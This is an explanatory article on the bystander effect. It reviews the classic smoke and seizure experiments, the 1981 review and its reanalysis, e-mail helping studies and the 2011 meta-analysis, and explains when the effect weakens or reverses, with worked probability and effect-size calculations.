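# When the Bystander Effect Weakens or Reverses: The Meta-Analytic Evidence

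## What is the bystander effect, and how is it measured?

The bystander effect is the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present than when they are alone. The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley established it in New York in the late 1960s by staging emergencies. The size of the effect varies considerably between experiments, and in some, especially those with a dangerous attacker, it disappears or reverses, so that people help more readily in company than alone. Working out when this happens requires distinguishing whether each bystander helps from whether the victim receives help, which writers on the subject often confuse.

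The 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese, who was stabbed to death outside her home in New York, prompted research on the bystander effect. The *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping or calling the police. Commentators blamed apathy and the alienation of city life, but Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was itself the cause. Each neighbour could see lights and figures in other windows, and so knew that others were watching, but could not tell what they were doing. The experiments do not depend on the newspaper's account, parts of which are now in doubt. The figure of 38 is disputed, as Urschler (2016) notes in *To help, or not to help, that is not the only question*, and at least one neighbour apparently shouted at the attacker.

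### The smoke-filled room and the overheard seizure

In one experiment, Latané and Darley had Columbia University students fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke came in through a wall vent. Within four minutes there was enough smoke to interfere with seeing and breathing. According to *Bystander intervention and social psychology* (Nida, 2024), 75 percent of the students who waited alone left the room to report the smoke. Among students who waited with two confederates, actors who posed as participants and had been told to do nothing, only 10 percent reported it. When three real participants waited together, none of them knowing that the emergency was staged, the figure was 38 percent.

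Somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups, or 38 percent. Urschler mistakenly gives this as 38 percent of participants. Only three of the 24 people in those groups reported the smoke, which is 12.5 percent.

In the seizure experiment, Darley and Latané put each student alone in a small room to discuss the personal problems of college life over an intercom with other students, whose voices were actually tape recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and, when his turn came again, began to stammer, choke and plead for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. To help, the student had to leave the room and tell an assistant down the hall.

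Of the 13 students who believed that they alone could hear the victim, 85 percent reported the seizure before his microphone cut out. The rate was 62 percent among the 26 who believed that one other person was listening, and 31 percent among the 13 who believed that four others were. Later retellings tend to omit that these rates include only reports made before the microphone cut out. The experimenters waited six minutes in all, and by then every student in the first group had reported the seizure, as had 62 percent of those who believed that four others were listening. Average response times rose with the number of supposed listeners, from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166.

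When the experimenter came in to end the session, many of the students who had stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still undecided about whether to help. Students in the larger groups said afterwards that they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did. However, response rates were lower in larger groups, which is a reason for caution about studies that only ask people what they would do.

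### Three processes that could cause it

Latané and Darley divided helping into five steps. A bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility for acting, decide what to do, and do it. A bystander who fails at any step doesn't help. Psychologists usually name three processes through which other people's presence can cause such a failure, and *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, a January 2026 paper, still lists all three among the standard reasons bystanders don't help.

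Pluralistic ignorance disrupts how bystanders interpret an event. Many emergencies are ambiguous and can seem harmless. An unsure bystander glances at the others while trying to look composed. The others are doing the same, so each person sees calm faces and takes them as a sign that nothing is wrong. In the smoke experiment, the standard illustration, students who had stayed put told interviewers that the smoke was steam, smog, air-conditioning vapour or even "truth gas".

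Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less obliged to act because others could. In Urschler's simple picture, a lone witness carries all of the responsibility and each of ten witnesses carries a tenth. Nobody has measured responsibility this way, and in the seizure experiment the rate of helping fell more slowly than those fractions would imply. Darley and Latané also argued that blame for doing nothing spreads across a group, and that a person who cannot see the others may assume one of them is already getting help, in which case a second helper would be unnecessary or might get in the way.

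The third process, evaluation apprehension, is the fear of looking foolish in front of others. Nida's example is a passer-by who steps out of a crowd to resuscitate an unconscious man and finds that the man is merely drunk. The mistake is embarrassing, and a larger audience makes it more so. (Older papers call this audience inhibition, and use "social influence" for pluralistic ignorance.)

Of the two experiments, the seizure experiment comes closest to isolating one of these processes, diffusion of responsibility. It used restricted communication, meaning that bystanders knew of one another but could not see or hear one another, so nobody's calm face could mislead the student and nobody was watching. Even so, the event was not perfectly clear to everyone. On a checklist that the students filled in after learning of the deception, 26 of 65 ticked that they had not known exactly what was happening,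 and 20 ticked that they had thought it was some sort of fake. Darley and Latané nonetheless judged from the students' nervousness and surprise that nearly all had believed in the seizure at the time.

The smoke experiment used full communication, in which bystanders can see or hear one another, whether or not they talk. All three processes could operate there, so the students' odd explanations for the smoke are evidence of pluralistic ignorance but don't rule out the other two.

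Nida ranks diffusion of responsibility as the most powerful of the three, but the experimental results do not clearly support that ranking. In the smoke experiment, two calm strangers in the same room cut the rate of reporting from 75 percent to 10 percent, while four unseen listeners in the other experiment cut it from 85 percent to 31 percent. But the emergencies were different, and the bystander in the smoke experiment was also a potential victim, so comparing the two experiments cannot show whether the ranking is right.

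### The individual's chance of helping and the victim's chance of being helped

Researchers write the probability that a given person helps as P_A when that person is alone and P_I when they are in a group. The bystander effect is the finding that P_I is smaller than P_A. A victim cares more about P_G, the probability that at least one person in the group helps.

Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, complains that some articles and undergraduate textbooks define the bystander effect solely as a lower chance of receiving help (P_G). The essay *Bystander Apathy* similarly defines it as larger groups being less likely to act "not just individually, but collectively". The collective claim is much stronger than the individual one, and it can be false when the bystander effect is real.

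If the members of a group act independently of one another, a short calculation links the two chances. One person fails to help with probability 1 − P_I. All N people fail to help with probability (1 − P_I) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case the victim gets help, so:

P_G = 1 − (1 − P_I)^N

Suppose, as an invented example, that a person helps 50 percent of the time when alone and 30 percent of the time in a group of three. This is a bystander effect, since each person is less likely to help in the group. But the victim's chance of being helped rises from 50 percent to about 66 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), because there are three people who might help. If each person in the group helped only 15 percent of the time, the victim's chance would be 39 percent, lower than with a lone witness. The break-even point in this example is a P_I (each person's rate of helping in the group)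 of about 21 percent.

The same calculation for the seizure experiment shows that the number of listeners made almost no difference to whether the victim had help by the time the microphone cut out. With one listener, 85 percent of victims would have had help. With two listeners, each helping 62 percent of the time, the figure is 86 percent, and with five listeners, each helping 31 percent of the time, it is 84 percent. But help would have come later in the larger groups. Darley and Latané did this calculation for different moments and found that 45 seconds into the seizure, about half of the victims with a single listener would have had help, compared with none of those with five. Such a delay is serious when minutes matter, and a study that records only whether help eventually came will miss it.

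In the smoke experiment, someone reported the smoke in 38 percent of three-student groups, compared with 75 percent of students who were alone. If each student in a group had been as likely to report it as a student alone, at least one would have done so in 98 percent of groups. The claim about groups in *Bystander Apathy* is therefore true of the smoke experiment, which is the one the essay cites, but not of the seizure experiment.

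The formula assumes that bystanders act independently. This does little harm when the companions are tape recordings, because the groups are hypothetical. But people in a real room influence one another, and once somebody has gone for help the rest have less reason to go. For real groups, Latané and Steve Nida's 1981 review therefore used the observed P_G and solved the formula for P_I, instead of simply counting the helpers. For the smoke groups this gives a P_I between 14 and 15 percent, close to the 12.5 percent (three of 24 people) who reported the smoke. The review found that individuals were less likely to help in groups in the great majority of studies, but the results for the victim's chance of getting help were much less consistent.

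### How a meta-analysis measures the effect

With only 13 people in a condition, a few unusual students can change a percentage a lot. A meta-analysis deals with this by combining many studies. The analyst collects all the studies of a question that meet stated criteria, converts their results to a common scale, averages them with more weight on the more precise studies, and checks whether they differ from one another by more than chance would produce.

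Studies measure help in different ways, such as how many seconds a person takes to help, whether they help at all, or how many people reply to a request, so comparing results requires a common scale. One such scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical distance of a person's score from the group's average), with a small downward correction because small samples exaggerate the difference. In bystander research, a negative g means people helped less in company than alone. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

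For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst first converts the percentages to g, usually through the odds of helping. A standard conversion gives the seizure results a g of about −0.7 for one other listener and −1.3 for four. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reports a considerably smaller average effect of −0.35 across the studies it combined. On the same conversion, −0.35 corresponds to a drop from 50 percent of people helping when alone to about 35 percent helping when others are present.

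Because the effect can vary between studies, analysts look for moderators, which are features of the situation or the study that go with a larger or smaller effect, such as the presence of an attacker. They group the studies by that feature and compare the average g of each group. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because the studies were not randomly assigned to have attackers or not. Studies with attackers may also differ from the rest in their decade, their participants or the kind of help they asked for. Stalder notes this limitation in his own comparison of restricted and full communication.

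A meta-analysis can average study results with a fixed-effect or a random-effects model. A fixed-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only through sampling error. A random-effects model lets the true effect vary between studies and estimates the average of those effects. Both give more precise studies more weight, but the random-effects model adds the variation between studies to each study's own uncertainty, which makes the weights more equal.

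The choice between a fixed-effect and a random-effects average can matter a lot. In an invented example, one study has 400 participants and a g of −0.1, and another has 44 participants and a g of −0.7. The fixed-effect average is about −0.16, close to the large study's result. The random-effects average, using a standard estimate of how much the true effect varies between studies, is about −0.33, with a margin of error three times as wide. The random-effects assumption seems more natural for the bystander effect, since smoke, a seizure and a street fight probably don't all share a single true effect. But it gives small studies more weight, and small studies with striking results are the most likely to be published.

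The bystander effect is weaker under a given condition when g is negative but closer to zero than under other conditions. It is reversed when g is positive, meaning that P_I exceeds P_A.

A bystander effect should be called "absent" only when g is near zero and the margin of error is narrow enough to exclude an effect of any importance. Researchers often use the word when they have only failed to find a statistically significant difference, which is easy to do with small samples. In the seizure experiment, students who thought they were alone and students who believed there was one other listener did not differ significantly in speed. But 85 percent of the first group helped during the seizure, against 62 percent of the second, so the result doesn't show that the effect was absent. Those percentages give a g of −0.7, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −1.6 to +0.25, which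 includes both a very large bystander effect and a small reversal.

Terms such as "weakens" and "reverses" describe each individual's chance of helping. The victim's chance of being helped can rise with more bystanders even while each one is less likely to help. If 50 percent of people help when alone, the average effect of −0.35 means that about 35 percent help in company. The victim's chance of help is then 50 percent with one bystander, 58 percent with two who act independently, and 73 percent with three.

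## What did the reviews of 1981 find?

Latané and Nida's 1981 review, in the journal *Psychological Bulletin*, took in ten years of experiments on group size and helping.

Barleben and O'Mahony report in *Bystander Effect* that the review covered at least 6,000 people, and that individuals helped more often alone than in company in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 percent of people helped when alone, against fewer than 53 percent in groups. This difference is a g of about −0.5, using the same conversion that gave −0.7 and −1.3 for the seizure experiment.

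If the presence of others made no difference, a split as one-sided as 48 to 8 would come up about once in 40 million tries. Some experimenters compared several group sizes with the same lone participants, so the comparisons are not fully independent and the true odds are less extreme, though not by enough to matter. The count also ignores the size of each difference, so a comparison in which the presence of others cut helping by two percentage points counts as much as one in which it cut helping by fifty.

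Latané and Nida also wrote a chapter with D. W. Wilson, "The Effects of Group Size on Helping Behavior", for a book on altruism published the same year. Nida later put the total across the two publications at nearly a hundred comparisons and said that people helped less in groups "almost without exception". That is a little strong, since eight exceptions in 56 is one in seven.

### Real groups, simulated groups and communication

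Latané and Nida sorted the experiments by the kind of group and by whether its members could communicate. In a real group, several naive bystanders face the emergency together. A simulated group, which they call "bogus", has one real participant. The others are confederates or people the participant only believes are there, like the recorded voices in the seizure experiment. Communication was restricted in some simulated groups and full in others, but it was full in all the real groups.

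The figure of 56 probably covers only the simulated groups. Stalder went back to the review's raw data and tabulated 23 results for simulated groups under restricted communication and 32 under full communication. He left out one restricted-communication study because it gave no exact group size, and including it makes 56. Real groups add another 36 results, for a total of 92, which is close to Nida's figure of one hundred.

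Experimenters could directly observe the victim's chance of getting help only in real groups. For simulated groups, which had one real participant, Latané and Nida used the formula to estimate it from that participant's behavior.

That estimate is least reliable when the companions are confederates, because confederates are told to stay passive, while real strangers may act. In the smoke experiment, 10 percent of people sitting with two passive confederates reported the smoke. The formula converts this to 27 percent for a group of three, but 38 percent of real groups reported it. With only eight real groups, that difference amounts to less than one group, which is too small to prove anything. Still, using confederates may well make the presence of others seem to reduce helping more than it usually does.

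Individuals were less likely to help in larger groups, whatever the kind of group. Stalder calculated the correlation between group size and an individual's chance of helping as −.53 for simulated groups under restricted communication, −.39 for simulated groups under full communication and −.52 for real groups, all statistically significant (p < .01). A correlation measures how consistently one quantity falls as another rises, not how steeply, so these figures don't show which kind of group inhibited helping most. Latané and Nida's own comparison found that the presence of others inhibited individuals more under full than under restricted communication.

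### A corrected average

To estimate a victim's chance of being helped, Latané and Nida compared each group with the lone participants from the same experiment. Under full communication, victims were significantly less likely to get help from a group than from one person, whether the group was simulated or real. Under restricted communication, victims were slightly more likely to get help from a group (89 percent) than from one person (84 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant. Latané and Nida concluded that a victim is generally more likely to be helped when only one person witnesses the emergency.

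Stalder found that the correct average for lone participants was 82 percent, not 84, and Nida confirmed the correction. Latané and Nida had apparently added up 24 percentages, including one from a study that reported no matching group result, and then divided by 23. With the correction, victims in these experiments were 7 percentage points, rather than 5, more likely to get help from a group than from a lone participant, and the difference became statistically significant (p < .03).

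The corrected result is not strong. The published test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 13 points for the advantage of groups. That interval is probably too narrow, because the test treats the 23 group results as independent even though they share only 13 sets of lone participants.

Stalder also averaged the victim's chance of being helped for each group size. The table gives his averages for up to five witnesses, with the number of results in each average in parentheses.

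| Witnesses | Restricted communication, simulated groups | Full communication, simulated groups | Full communication, real groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% (13) | 80% (17) | 61% (32) |
| 2 | 87% (10) | 68% (22) | 51% (24) |
| 3 | 91% (4) | 63% (6) | 49% (4) |
| 4 | 84% (3) | 86% (3) | none |
| 5 | 93% (5) | 99% (1) | 58% (4) |

Under restricted communication, a single witness helps 80 percent of the time, and a victim with two witnesses gets help 87 percent of the time. If the two witnesses act independently, each helps about 64 percent of the time, because the chance that both fail to help is then 0.36 × 0.36, or about 13 percent. This is approximate, since 87 percent is an average over ten results. With a second witness, each person is about 16 points less likely to help, but the victim is 7 points more likely to be helped. The victim would be worse off only if each person's chance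 of helping fell below about 55 percent.

With simulated groups under full communication, lone participants helped 80 percent of the time, but a second witness lowered the victim's chance of getting help to 68 percent, which means that each person helped only about 43 percent of the time. In real groups, the victim's chance fell from 61 percent with one witness to 51 percent. Each person in those groups helped about 30 percent of the time and would have needed to help 38 percent of the time for the victim to be as likely to get help as with one witness.

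Latané and Nida argued that diffusion of responsibility is the only one of the three processes that operates under restricted communication. A second witness reduced helping by 16 points when out of sight and hearing, and by 37 points when he or she could be seen or heard. If they are right, pluralistic ignorance and evaluation apprehension together account for the extra 21 points. Diffusion of responsibility might still be the largest of the three, as Nida holds, but it would account for less than half of the 37-point drop. The two sets of experiments may differ in other ways too, although 80 percent of people on their own helped in both, which is some evidence that the emergencies were about equally compelling.

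Stalder concludes that diffusion of responsibility may be too weak on its own to outweigh the advantage of having more potential helpers. He also speculates that knowing others are there, without seeing them do nothing, makes people more aware that they ought to help. Horowitz (1971), which found the largest group advantage of the restricted-communication experiments, fits this idea. It tested members of social-service groups, who presumably share a norm of helping, and groups outdid lone participants by 43 points.

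The murder of Kitty Genovese, at least as Darley and Latané described it, was a case of restricted communication, so it falls in the category where victims did slightly better with more witnesses. Stalder suggests several ways to reconcile the case with this finding. The attack may have been so extreme that even a lone witness would have failed to act. The neighbour who shouted may count as a helper, though an inadequate one. And if other neighbours heard the shout, they were no longer cut off from one another. One case is not enough to decide between these possibilities. Groups of people in separate flats, offices or classrooms are common, but the best-known examples of the bystander effect mostly involve people who could see one another.

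### Group size and the weighting of studies

Latané and Nida's paired comparisons treated all groups of two or more people as one category. Stalder objects that this discards information and that statisticians now advise against it. He instead correlated group size with the victim's chance of being helped. The correlation was .34 under restricted communication, so victims tended to get help more often as groups grew. It was close to zero for simulated groups under full communication (−.03) and for real groups (−.05). The correlation across all the data was .13, which was not statistically significant.

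The correlation of .34 is only just significant. With 36 data points, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about .01 to about .60. The largest group size, eight, is an estimate. Participants in that study (Thalhofer, 1971) were told only that "many" others were involved, and Stalder calculated the number by working backwards from Latané and Nida's formula. He found that adding another study, in which participants heard of "several" others, raised the correlation to .40 if he assumed a group of eight there as well. The correlation therefore seems fairly likely to be positive, but its exact size is uncertain.

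The correlations under full communication are near zero because the victim's chance of being helped first falls and then rises as witnesses are added, and the two trends cancel out. In the simulated groups, it falls from 80 percent with one witness to 68 with two and 63 with three, then rises to 86 with four and 99 with five. But the fall rests on 28 results and the rise on only four, one of which supplies the 99 percent. The correlations also compare victims across experiments that staged different emergencies, while the paired tests compare groups and lone people within the same experiment. The paired tests are therefore better evidence on whether a victim is better off with one witness or with two or three who can see one another, and they favour the lone witness.

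Latané and Nida also gave every comparison equal weight, however many people took part in it, and this choice affects the general conclusion more. They acknowledged that weighting by sample size gave a slightly different answer, in which groups were at least as likely to help as lone individuals. Stalder grants that they had reasons for basing their conclusion on the unweighted figures.

The experiments ranged from seizures to requests for money, and equal weights keep one very large study of a trivial request from dominating the average, as it otherwise could. But equal weights also give small studies with striking results a lot of influence, even more than a random-effects average does. The answer changes with the weighting, which implies that groups did better in the larger experiments than in the smaller ones. The small studies may have exaggerated how much the presence of others harms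 victims, or researchers may have been able to recruit large samples only for mild situations in which people help readily. The review's averages cannot distinguish between these explanations. Stalder concludes that the general question of whether there is safety in numbers is unresolved or has a mixed answer. The weighting dispute concerns the victim's chance of getting help, and Stalder says that the finding about individuals still stands.

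### Requests for help by e-mail

E-mail requests are an independent check on the restricted-communication result, because recipients normally cannot see whether anyone else has answered. Stalder re-analysed three studies of these requests.

Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, sent a message to 400 graduate students at their university. The sender posed as a student who could not find the web address of the campus library, and the message contained two deliberate spelling mistakes to make it look hasty. The address line, which used fictitious names, and the wording led each recipient to believe that 0, 1, 14 or 49 others had received the same request. Replies came from 38 percent of students who thought they were the only recipient, 33 percent of those who thought there was one other, and 14 percent in both the 14-other and 49-other groups.

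Blair and colleagues set pluralistic ignorance aside as an explanation because the request was explicit and nobody could mistake it for something harmless. That leaves diffusion of responsibility, but not in the simple form in which each person carries an equal share. One extra recipient made no significant difference, although equal shares would have halved the responsibility. Going from 15 recipients to 50 made no significant difference either. Blair and colleagues suggest that this plateau is partly mechanical, because many e-mail programs show only the first 10 to 15 names and the two long lists may have looked alike. List size also had no detectable effect on how much help people gave once they had decided to reply.

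The student asking for the address would still have had a better chance of getting a useful reply by writing to more people. Some replies were merely polite, so it is fairer to count only those with instructions or a link. These came from 34 percent of lone recipients and 11 percent of those who thought they were one of 15. If 15 people each have an 11 percent chance of replying usefully, the chance of at least one useful reply is about 83 percent.

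The other two studies used real groups of recipients, which the 1981 review lacked under restricted communication. Barron and Yechiam (2002) e-mailed 240 people at the Technion, a university in Haifa, either singly or in groups of five, to ask whether it had a biology faculty. The Tribune's *E-mail individually for better response* (2002) reports that half of the people addressed in groups did not reply, compared with 36 (evidently a percentage) of those addressed singly. If each of five recipients independently has a 50 percent chance of replying, the chance of at least one reply is 97 percent, compared with 64 percent for a single recipient. The following year, the same pair asked people to fill in an online survey. Nearly 17 percent of those contacted individually opened it, compared with 6 percent of those contacted through a mailing list. In all three studies, Stalder found that as the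 number of recipients rose, each recipient became less likely to help but the sender became more likely to get help.

A later experiment, *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context*, found rates very close to Blair's. A student named Paola asked for some documents by e-mail, and 36 percent of those who got the request alone sent them, against 12.5 percent of those who saw 14 other addressees. But when the experimenters first primed people to think about helping, the rates were 39 percent alone and 43 percent with other addressees. With about 40 people in each group, that 4-point difference is well within chance, so it is not evidence of a reversal. The bystander effect's disappearance after priming does suggest that it is fragile in e-mail.

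None of these results measure how quickly help came. A chat-room study by Markey (2000), which Blair and colleagues summarise, recorded how long it took to get help in 400 chat rooms with 2 to 19 other people. Help took longer when more people were present, but the number hardly mattered if the person asking addressed somebody by name. Markey did not assign people to rooms at random and had no rooms with a lone bystander, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, it agrees with the delay in the seizure experiment.

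### What the experiments had left out

Most of the emergencies in the 1981 review were not dangerous to potential helpers. Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) write in *The unresponsive bystander* that earlier research mainly studied non-dangerous, non-violent emergencies. A Hodder Education magazine article gives falling bookcases and non-violent crimes as typical examples, and adds that when experimenters did stage violence, the potential danger was minimal.

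The review did include an experiment on a violent theft, Schwartz and Gottlieb's "Crime in Jerusalem" (1976), but the four other witnesses in it were imaginary. Simulated groups are in general badly suited to studying danger. A participant who faces an attacker may want to know whether the people nearby would help, and a recorded voice or a confederate told to sit still offers little prospect of that. A test of danger would have needed to compare real groups facing an apparent attacker with lone participants facing the same one.

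Besides the gap on danger, the review could not establish whether friends or colleagues behave differently from strangers, because the bystanders in nearly all the experiments did not know one another. Experimenters had already begun to vary how clear the emergency was, notably Clark and Word in the early 1970s, but the review mainly divided the studies by type of group and communication.

Latané and Nida's method also limited what they could learn. They compared average percentages and tested the differences, but they did not convert each study's result to a common effect size such as g or test statistically whether features like danger went with larger or smaller effects. In their own 2011 review, Fischer and colleagues describe the earlier one as "not a quantitative meta-analysis in the modern sense" and say it was the last systematic review of bystander research before theirs.

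## What did the 2011 meta-analysis find?

Fischer and colleagues ran the kind of analysis that Latané and Nida's review had lacked thirty years earlier. They collected the bystander literature from the 1960s to 2010, expressed the results as Hedges' g, and tested whether features such as danger were associated with a larger or smaller effect. The fixed-effect average was g = −0.35, from 105 independent effect sizes and more than 7,700 participants. An individual was less likely to help when others were present, but the drop was smaller than the famous early experiments suggested, and smaller in dangerous emergencies than in non-dangerous ones.

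"Independent" here means that no participant is counted twice, as some lone participants were in the 1981 review. When an experiment compared several group sizes with the same lone participants, the analyst has to merge the groups or pick one. In the seizure experiment, 20 of the 39 students who believed that others were listening helped, compared with 11 of the 13 who believed they were alone. Merging the groups in this way gives a g of about −0.9, in place of −0.7 for one other listener and −1.3 for four, and loses the information about group size. Fischer and colleagues presumably examined group size separately, because *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency* cites them for the finding that the effect grows with the number of bystanders.

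Each effect size is based on about 73 people on average. A study of that size, with half the people alone and half in company, can estimate g only to within about 0.5. Even if the true effect were −0.35 in every emergency, about seven in ten such studies would not show a statistically significant difference. The total number of participants is not much larger than the 6,000 or more in the 1981 review, despite three more decades of research. Unless the 2011 inclusion rules excluded many of the early experiments, those experiments still supply most of the data.

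To test moderators, the researchers had to sort studies by features such as whether a perpetrator was present, whether the risk of helping was injury or something else, and who the other bystanders were. Most of these features are matters of fact, but rating danger takes judgement. Fischer and colleagues write of situations "perceived as dangerous" but do not specify in their abstract who perceived the danger. If coders rated it from the published descriptions, their ratings may not match what participants felt at the time. This matters more for smoke in a waiting room, which a coder could reasonably rate as dangerous or not, than for a staged assault.

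### What −0.35 means in percentages

Converting g to percentages takes an assumption. Suppose that everyone has some degree of willingness to help and acts when it passes a threshold, and that willingness follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. Then multiplying g by π/√3, about 1.81, gives the logarithm of the odds ratio:

ln(odds of helping in company ÷ odds of helping alone) = 1.81 × g

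The odds of helping are the number of people who help for each one who does not. An effect size of g = −0.35 converts to a log odds ratio of −0.63, or an odds ratio of 0.53, so the presence of others roughly halves the odds of helping. If 50 percent of people help when alone, about 35 percent would help when others are present.

The same odds ratio corresponds to different percentage-point drops in helping, depending on how likely people are to help when alone. The last column of the table shows P_G for two people who act independently.

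| Helps when alone | Each person helps in company | Victim gets help from at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 22% |
| 50% | 35% | 57% |
| 80% | 68% | 90% |

(Rounding 34.6 to 35 before applying the formula gives 58 percent in the middle row.) In every row, a victim is more likely to get help with two witnesses than with one, but the advantage is small when few people help at all. In that case, a g of about −0.38 would eliminate it. If people who are alone help 50 percent of the time, the advantage disappears at a g of about −0.49. The average effect is therefore fairly close to the size at which a second witness stops improving the victim's chances of getting help.

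Another reason the figures for pairs are approximate is that the 105 effect sizes cover groups of many sizes. If the effect grows with group size, −0.35 probably exaggerates the drop for two people and understates it for larger groups. The average also mixes situations in which bystanders could see one another with situations in which they could not, the distinction that mattered most to the victim in the 1981 data. With the same conversion, Stalder's averages for pairs in simulated groups correspond to a g of about −0.45 under restricted communication and about −0.9 under full communication.

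The 2011 average is smaller than the roughly −0.5 that the 1981 percentages imply, probably for two reasons. Groups did better in the larger experiments, which a fixed-effect average weights more heavily than the 1981 review did. Later studies also found weaker effects.

### The conditions that went with a weaker effect

The first six rows of the table come from the abstract by Fischer and colleagues. The last two come from Urschler, who summarised the meta-analysis in a dissertation that Fischer supervised. Neither source gives a separate average for each side of a comparison, so the table shows only the direction of each difference.

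| Feature | Weaker bystander effect | Stronger bystander effect |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | dangerous emergency | non-dangerous emergency |
| Perpetrator | present | not present |
| Cost of helping | physical | non-physical |
| Sex of the bystanders | all male | not all male |
| Kind of bystander | naive | passive confederates, or people present only virtually |
| Relationship | not strangers | strangers |
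| Setting | field | laboratory |
| Date of study | later | before 1975 |

Urschler adds that the effect appears regardless of the participant's or victim's sex and in nearly all age groups, and that it is stronger in cities than in rural areas.

All of these results concern the gap between P_A and P_I, not how much people help overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 percent of people alone and 40 percent in company help somebody who has dropped a heavy box, while 30 percent alone and 27 percent in company step into a fight. The bystander effect is much weaker in the fight, with a g of about −0.1 instead of −0.45, but people help less there whether or not they have company. Urschler cites experiments in which the prospect of physical harm, such as an electric shock, made people less willing to help when little was at stake for the victim. But in summarising the meta-analysis, Urschler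 writes that bystanders in company are more willing to act in dangerous emergencies than in non-dangerous ones. That may be true, but it is a claim about overall helping, which a comparison of gaps cannot establish.

Fischer and colleagues group the findings about male, naive and familiar bystanders under the idea that other people can provide physical support. Someone thinking of confronting an attacker has more reason to do so if the people nearby look able and likely to join in, unlike recorded voices or passive confederates.

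If this idea is right, these features should matter most where force is useful. An extra man or a friend in the room is of no physical use when somebody needs directions or a reply to an email. If male, naive or familiar bystanders weakened the effect just as much in harmless situations, physical support could not be the reason. Testing this would require comparing the features separately within dangerous and non-dangerous emergencies, but the results in the abstract compare one feature at a time.

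The result for naive bystanders also depends on how one scores a group. In the smoke experiment, scoring each group of three real students as one unit gives a g of about −0.9, and scoring the students individually gives about −1.7. With two passive confederates, g is about −1.8. Depending on the scoring, then, the effect with naive bystanders is either about half as large as with confederates or nearly as large. A meta-analysis that mixed the two scoring methods would find a weaker effect for naive bystanders even if real strangers inhibited each individual as much as confederates do.

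The 1981 data support only part of the 2011 contrast. Stalder's averages for pairs imply a g of about −0.7 in real groups, which falls between the −0.9 with simulated companions under full communication and the −0.45 with companions the participant could not see or hear. Fischer and colleagues grouped confederates with virtually present people, but the two may not belong in the same category.

The sex of the bystanders raises a similar problem. In a study with naive groups, the bystanders are the participants, so an all-male group of bystanders is also an all-male sample. The bystander effect might be weaker in such groups because men are less inhibited by the presence of others, at least in the kinds of emergency that experimenters staged, rather than because they expect physical help from one another. Only studies that hold the participants' sex constant and vary the confederates' sex can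 separate these explanations.

A 2008 experiment by Mark Levine and Simon Crowther, described by Urschler, gives some support to the finding about strangers. Participants imagined an emergency in the presence of strangers, students or friends. The usual bystander effect appeared among those who imagined strangers or students, and was weaker among those who imagined friends. The experiment avoids the problem of comparing studies that differ in several ways at once, although it measured imagined rather than actual behavior. It also doesn't show why friends made a difference. They may be easier to coordinate with, less embarrassing to be wrong in front of, or more likely to help.

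A field study can produce a smaller g than a laboratory study because fewer people notice the emergency. Suppose that among people who notice, 80 percent help when alone and 60 percent help in company, which is a g of about −0.54. In a laboratory nearly everyone notices. If only half of the passers-by on a busy street notice, then 40 percent of all passers-by help when alone and 30 percent in company, and g shrinks to about −0.24, even though company has the same influence on those who notice. Urschler takes the weaker effect in field studies as good news, because field studies are closer to real life than laboratory ones, but this difference in noticing could produce it.

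Urschler suggests that the effect has declined since 1975 because people have learned about it, perhaps from debriefings after experiments. In a 1978 study by Arthur Beaman and others, people who had heard a 50-minute lecture on bystander behaviour were more likely to help than people who had not. But few members of the public have attended such a lecture or taken part in a bystander experiment, so this could explain a decline among psychology students at most. A more mundane possibility is that the first studies of a new phenomenon tend to be small and striking, and later ones test its limits.

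### Weaker under danger, or gone?

Fischer and colleagues write that danger "attenuated" the bystander effect, but some later writers have stated this more strongly. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* says the effect "does not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies". Urschler is inconsistent, writing in one place that the effect disappears in highly dangerous situations and in another that it shrinks in dangerous ones and reverses when a perpetrator is present. But Fischer and colleagues also list the presence of a perpetrator among the factors that attenuated the effect.

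A significant moderator means that two averages differ, but it doesn't mean that either is zero. To use invented numbers, if the average g were −0.45 in safe emergencies and −0.2 in dangerous ones, danger would have weakened the effect by more than half, but people in dangerous emergencies would still be less likely to help when others were present. The effect would be "attenuated" in those emergencies, but it would be wrong to say that it "does not hold".

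The stronger claim has some basis in the abstract, which also mentions "non-negative bystander effects in certain dangerous emergencies" and calls this new. The phrase covers both no effect and a reversal, but only in some dangerous emergencies. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such results there were and how precise they were, because chance alone produces a few. If the true effect were −0.35 everywhere, about 7 of 105 average-sized studies would be expected to come out at zero or above. With a true effect of −0.2, it would be one study in five. A handful of dangerous emergencies with no visible bystander effect is therefore weak evidence that the effect was absent from them. Better evidence comes from experiments that staged an attack and found clearly more helping when other people were present.

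The opposite error is to leave out the moderators. According to McGill's *The Bystander Effect Started from a Lie*, the 2011 meta-analysis "firmly confirmed" the effect. That is a fair description of the overall average, but it omits the finding that the size of the effect depended on the situation, which Fischer and colleagues had set out to test.

### Did the analysis measure ambiguity?

Fischer and colleagues write that their results are consistent with the arousal-cost-reward model, which holds that people help to relieve their own distress at seeing an emergency, in whatever way is least burdensome to them. On this account, bystanders recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and more clearly as a real one, so they feel more arousal and help more.

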